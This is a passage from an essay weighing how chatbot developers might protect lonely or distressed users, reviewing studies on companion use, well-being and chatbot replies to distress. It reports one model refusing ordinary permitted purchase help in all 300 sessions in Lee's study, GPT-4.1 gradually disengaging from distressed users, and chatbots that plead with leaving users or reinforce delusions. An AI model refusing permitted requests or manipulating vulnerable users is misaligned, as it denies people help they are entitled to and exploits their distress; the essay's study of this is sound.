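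More intense use, however, went with higher well-being overall. The study's coefficients for people's stated main purpose suggest that lonely people don't fare worse the more they talk, even though the gap in well-being between companionship users and everyone else was wider among intense users. In the table, zero is the well-being of a person who uses the chatbots with average intensity and mainly for something other than companionship.

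| Intensity of use | Other main purpose | Mainly companionship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.30 | −0.41 | 0.71 |

Well-being hardly varies with intensity among the companionship users. The gap between them and the other users widens because the others report higher well-being the more intensely they use the chatbots. The estimate for companionship users is imprecise, so their well-being could rise or fall modestly with intensity. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, shows that only two of the seven questions used to measure intensity concern the amount of use. Others cover whether people are proud of using the chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Average agreement that they would be sorry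 was 5 out of 7.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the gap in well-being was larger for them than for people with many close ties, and their statistical tests favoured no meaningful difference. So the study gives developers no reason to treat isolated users differently.

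It also can't show that using the chatbots less would help anyone. Unhappy people may seek out companionship, or a divorce may cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. Single people in the survey reported lower well-being by almost exactly as much as companionship users did, but that doesn't show that marrying would make them happier. One of the researchers, Diyi Yang, said in an announcement by Stanford (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That is a claim about cause, which the data can't establish, according to the paper.

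The findings about disclosure have the same weakness. Among companionship users, those more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being. The most revealing conversations were largely about emotional distress, and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. People in distress have more distress to confide, and they would still be distressed if they didn't tell the chatbot.

Studies that follow people over time can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a year-long study of adults in four countries which suggests that each influences the other. People who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use later reported more emotional isolation. However, chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader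 measure of social connection. *Living with AI Companions*, the follow-up to the Character.AI survey, concluded that sustained companionship with chatbots predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. An illness could still explain both the companionship and the lower well-being, and most of the original participants had dropped out.

Even if companionship with a chatbot had harmed the widower, taking it away might not undo the harm. If he has lost touch with his friends over a year of evenings with the chatbot, they won't start calling again as soon as the developer shortens his conversations. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of stopping more directly, in an experiment where ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants. Their loneliness fell slightly, but most of them had used AI for productivity rather than company, so the result is weak evidence of how stopping would affect the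 widower.

### Relief in an evening and over a month

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time. In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a conversation with either the companion or a person. It did not change significantly after YouTube, and it rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing. Those who talked to the companion also ended up less lonely than they had expected. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the companion.

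Longer experiments are less encouraging. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, asked 296 first-year university students to either text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another student or write a short journal entry each day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely, although Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Those students were also the most likely to keep up the routine afterwards, so in this case people's choices about what to continue matched what had helped most.

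*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

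For the largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. By the end, these people were lonelier and less satisfied with life than the rest, showed more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which puts the full sample at 12,365. Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to AI might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making a person less inclined to go out.

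These results are compatible. A conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening and still replace a phone call that would have helped them more over a month. The comparisons also differ, since sitting alone with nothing to do for 15 minutes is worse than most people's ordinary lives.

It is less clear what the French result means for the widower. The researchers told people to have personal conversations that many of them would not have sought, and many participants presumably had company that a chatbot could displace, whereas he was going to eat alone anyway. A New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov also mentions reported less loneliness among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot, and they may resemble him more than students do. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also reports, from a separate study, that the effects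 depend heavily on context.

A developer could tell users about these findings. If the widower learns that a month of conversations may not cure his loneliness and carries on because he enjoys the evenings, the developer can no longer use soft paternalism to justify intervening.

### How chatbots answer people in distress

How much a conversation helps presumably depends on what the chatbot says. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages and replies to see how three systems respond when users reveal distress, ask for help with personal struggles or express significant beliefs. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated some of the transcripts, and the rest came from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

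A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. The researchers then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that would explain a system's behaviour. From these rewards they calculated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message.

GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users talk to many different characters. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to offer practical help than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika.

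Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 also became less likely to ask a follow-up question after a user expressed inner distress, with the probability falling by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability that it set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or, rarely, pushed back rose by about 4 points a week. Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual disengagement from people in distress.

This complicates the case for discounting engagement. Joshi and colleagues criticised follow-up questions for prolonging conversations, but for a person in distress they may be a large part of the support. A developer that trained its chatbot to ask fewer of them because they keep people up late could make it less attentive to someone who had just described a panic attack. The developer would need to treat a question about the panic attack differently from a teaser about what the chatbot could reveal next.

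The analysis doesn't show which replies were good for people. A user might be relieved when a chatbot stops asking how she feels, or might benefit from a referral to a doctor. The analysis also doesn't provide a fair ranking of the three products, because the researchers gathered the conversations in different ways and a few very long transcripts supplied most of the Replika messages.

### A fixed label or a passing situation

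Chu and colleagues measured vulnerability in two ways. They judged each message by its content and the conversation just before it, and they grouped users by their scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. The two measures can give different results, for example when a user with a high depression score asks for a soup recipe, or when someone with a low score has just learned that her brother has died.

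In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked high-scoring users fewer follow-up questions when their distress had an external cause, while Replika asked high-scoring users more when the cause was internal. Some of the groups were small, so neither result is firm. But they show why it matters which kind of vulnerability a developer responds to. If a developer trains a chatbot to be careful with every high-scoring user, the chatbot will be cautious with the man asking about soup but not with the bereaved woman.

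Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, treats vulnerability as a situation anyone can be in. Lee gave three language models a script in which a thirty-year-old says the day felt like dying, and then says people treat them as past their prime. In the last message, the user asks for a designer bag that will impress people, ways to meet someone famous, or help losing weight through appetite suppressants and perhaps surgery. The question about the bag would look like ordinary shopping on its own, but given the first two messages, Lee reads it as an attempt to fix the distress by buying something.

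All three models usually told the user that the purchase or change wouldn't solve the problem. Claude 4.6 then helped with it in none of 300 sessions, while GPT 5.4 helped in 274 and Grok 4.1 in 296. Lee thinks that refusing deprives users of their autonomy and that simply helping reinforces a harmful belief. Lee instead proposes that a chatbot help and add one brief cue that the distress may have another source.

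The proposal suits the bag purchase well. A bad purchase is a small harm that the buyer can usually undo, so by Feinberg's standard a bad day is hardly enough to disqualify her choice. Surgery is harder to undo, so a developer could reasonably have the chatbot suggest she wait before booking it. But Lee did not test the proposal on users, and the 900 sessions repeat only three scripts, so they can't show how the models treat distressed people in general.

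An advantage of treating vulnerability as a passing situation is that special treatment ends when the situation does. This suits the man with the secret mission but suits loneliness less well, because any harm to the widower would build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. To catch it, a developer would have to keep a record of him as a lonely person, which would again give him a fixed label.

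### Aiming protection at the lonely

A developer that wants to protect lonely users in particular first has to decide who they are. In the Character.AI survey, 11.8 percent of people named companionship as their main purpose, but 51 percent described their relationship with the chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". A rule for companionship users would cover about 130 of the people surveyed or about 580, depending on which question defined the group. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, Fréget and colleagues' plan for the French experiment, instead splits participants at 5 on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9, because 5 was the median in the pilot study. This is sensible for comparing two groups, but a developer that adopted it would class roughly half the population as lonely.

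Asking users whether they are lonely or distressed is better than inferring it from their emotional use of a chatbot. CRÉDOC (2026), a French research centre, found that 23 percent of people under 40 had an AI friend, lover or source of psychological support. Such relationships were more common among people who felt lonely or distressed, but data on emotional use would also include plenty of people who weren't lonely.

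If the developer instead inferred loneliness from private conversations, it would learn something that many people hide even from their families. It would also have a list of the users who are easiest to retain. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that findings like theirs could help someone optimise engagement among vulnerable people, and a company under pressure to grow might use the list that way even if it had drawn it up to protect those users.

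Targeting lonely people is also insulting. If the widower and his married neighbour have the same conversation at the same hour and the developer ends only the widower's, it treats his judgement as inferior because his wife died. Greater risk can justify more care, including giving lonely people more information, without justifying a rule that gives them less choice. A pharmacist who asks about allergies, for example, explains the risk, and the customer usually still decides.

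In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue for protecting everyone instead. About a quarter of users in a US survey had turned to AI for emotional support, and such conversations often begin with a practical task, such as drafting a tense email. Rules for companion apps would miss most of these users. The paper also reports that in Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, the preference for talking to a human about personal topics fell by 10.3 percent among people assigned to discuss them with ChatGPT.

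Shi and colleagues would require every chatbot to warn new users that it may change whom they turn to for support, and to notify them when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. They would also limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. The first warning would burden users very little. The notice could be tactless, for instance if it appeared just as a woman writing a eulogy began to describe her mother. The memory limit would be a greater burden, because a widower would have to explain his wife's death repeatedly.

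The choice between targeted and uniform protection is starker for a stronger measure, such as a midnight lock. Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 adult users are lonely and the developer knows which ones. Thirty percent of the lonely users regret their late-night chats, compared with 15 percent of the others. Half of the users with regrets would ask for a lock, and nobody else would.

| Who gets the lock | Regretful users covered | Regretful users missed | Users locked out without regrets |
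|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 60 | 120 | 140 |
| Everyone | 180 | 0 | 820 |
| Anyone who asks | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The lonely users are twice as likely to have regrets, but two-thirds of the people with regrets aren't lonely. Locking out only the lonely users therefore misses most of the people the lock should help and restricts 140 who are content. The voluntary lock covers more of the people with regrets and restricts only those who ask for it. If fewer than a third of the people with regrets asked for it, the rule for lonely users would reach more of them, though it would still restrict the 140.

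### Protections that people choose in advance

Voluntary protections can take forms other than a time limit. The widower might ask the chatbot to suggest ringing his daughter if he hasn't mentioned another person for a week. Someone who has had a manic episode might ask it to drop any role-play and contact her sister if she writes about not sleeping for several nights. Some people with bipolar disorder already do something similar with psychiatric advance directives, which they write while they are well to set out how they want others to treat them during an episode.

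A user's ability to cancel the instruction later should depend on the state she is in. The widower is as competent at midnight as he was at noon, so he should be able to cancel his, perhaps after a short wait. The woman's instruction is meant for a time when she may be unable to judge, and it would be useless if she could cancel it during the episode. The developer would still have to infer from her messages that the episode had begun, and would sometimes be wrong. But she accepted the risk of a needless call to her sister when she set up the instruction.

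A developer should offer these settings to everyone at sign-up, because offering them only to people it suspected of being lonely would reveal that suspicion. It should also keep users' choices of settings out of its advertising and engagement data. Otherwise, it could use requests for help with late nights to identify the people it could most easily keep awake.

Some people will need protection that they didn't choose. A man having his first episode of psychosis has had no reason to leave instructions, and a very lonely person may have nobody to name as a contact. Developers therefore still need minimum protections for every user, so that the chatbot doesn't reinforce delusions, plead with people who are leaving or ignore signs that someone may be suicidal. These protections don't require the developer to know who is lonely, and they still allow a widower to talk until two in the morning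 if he wants to.
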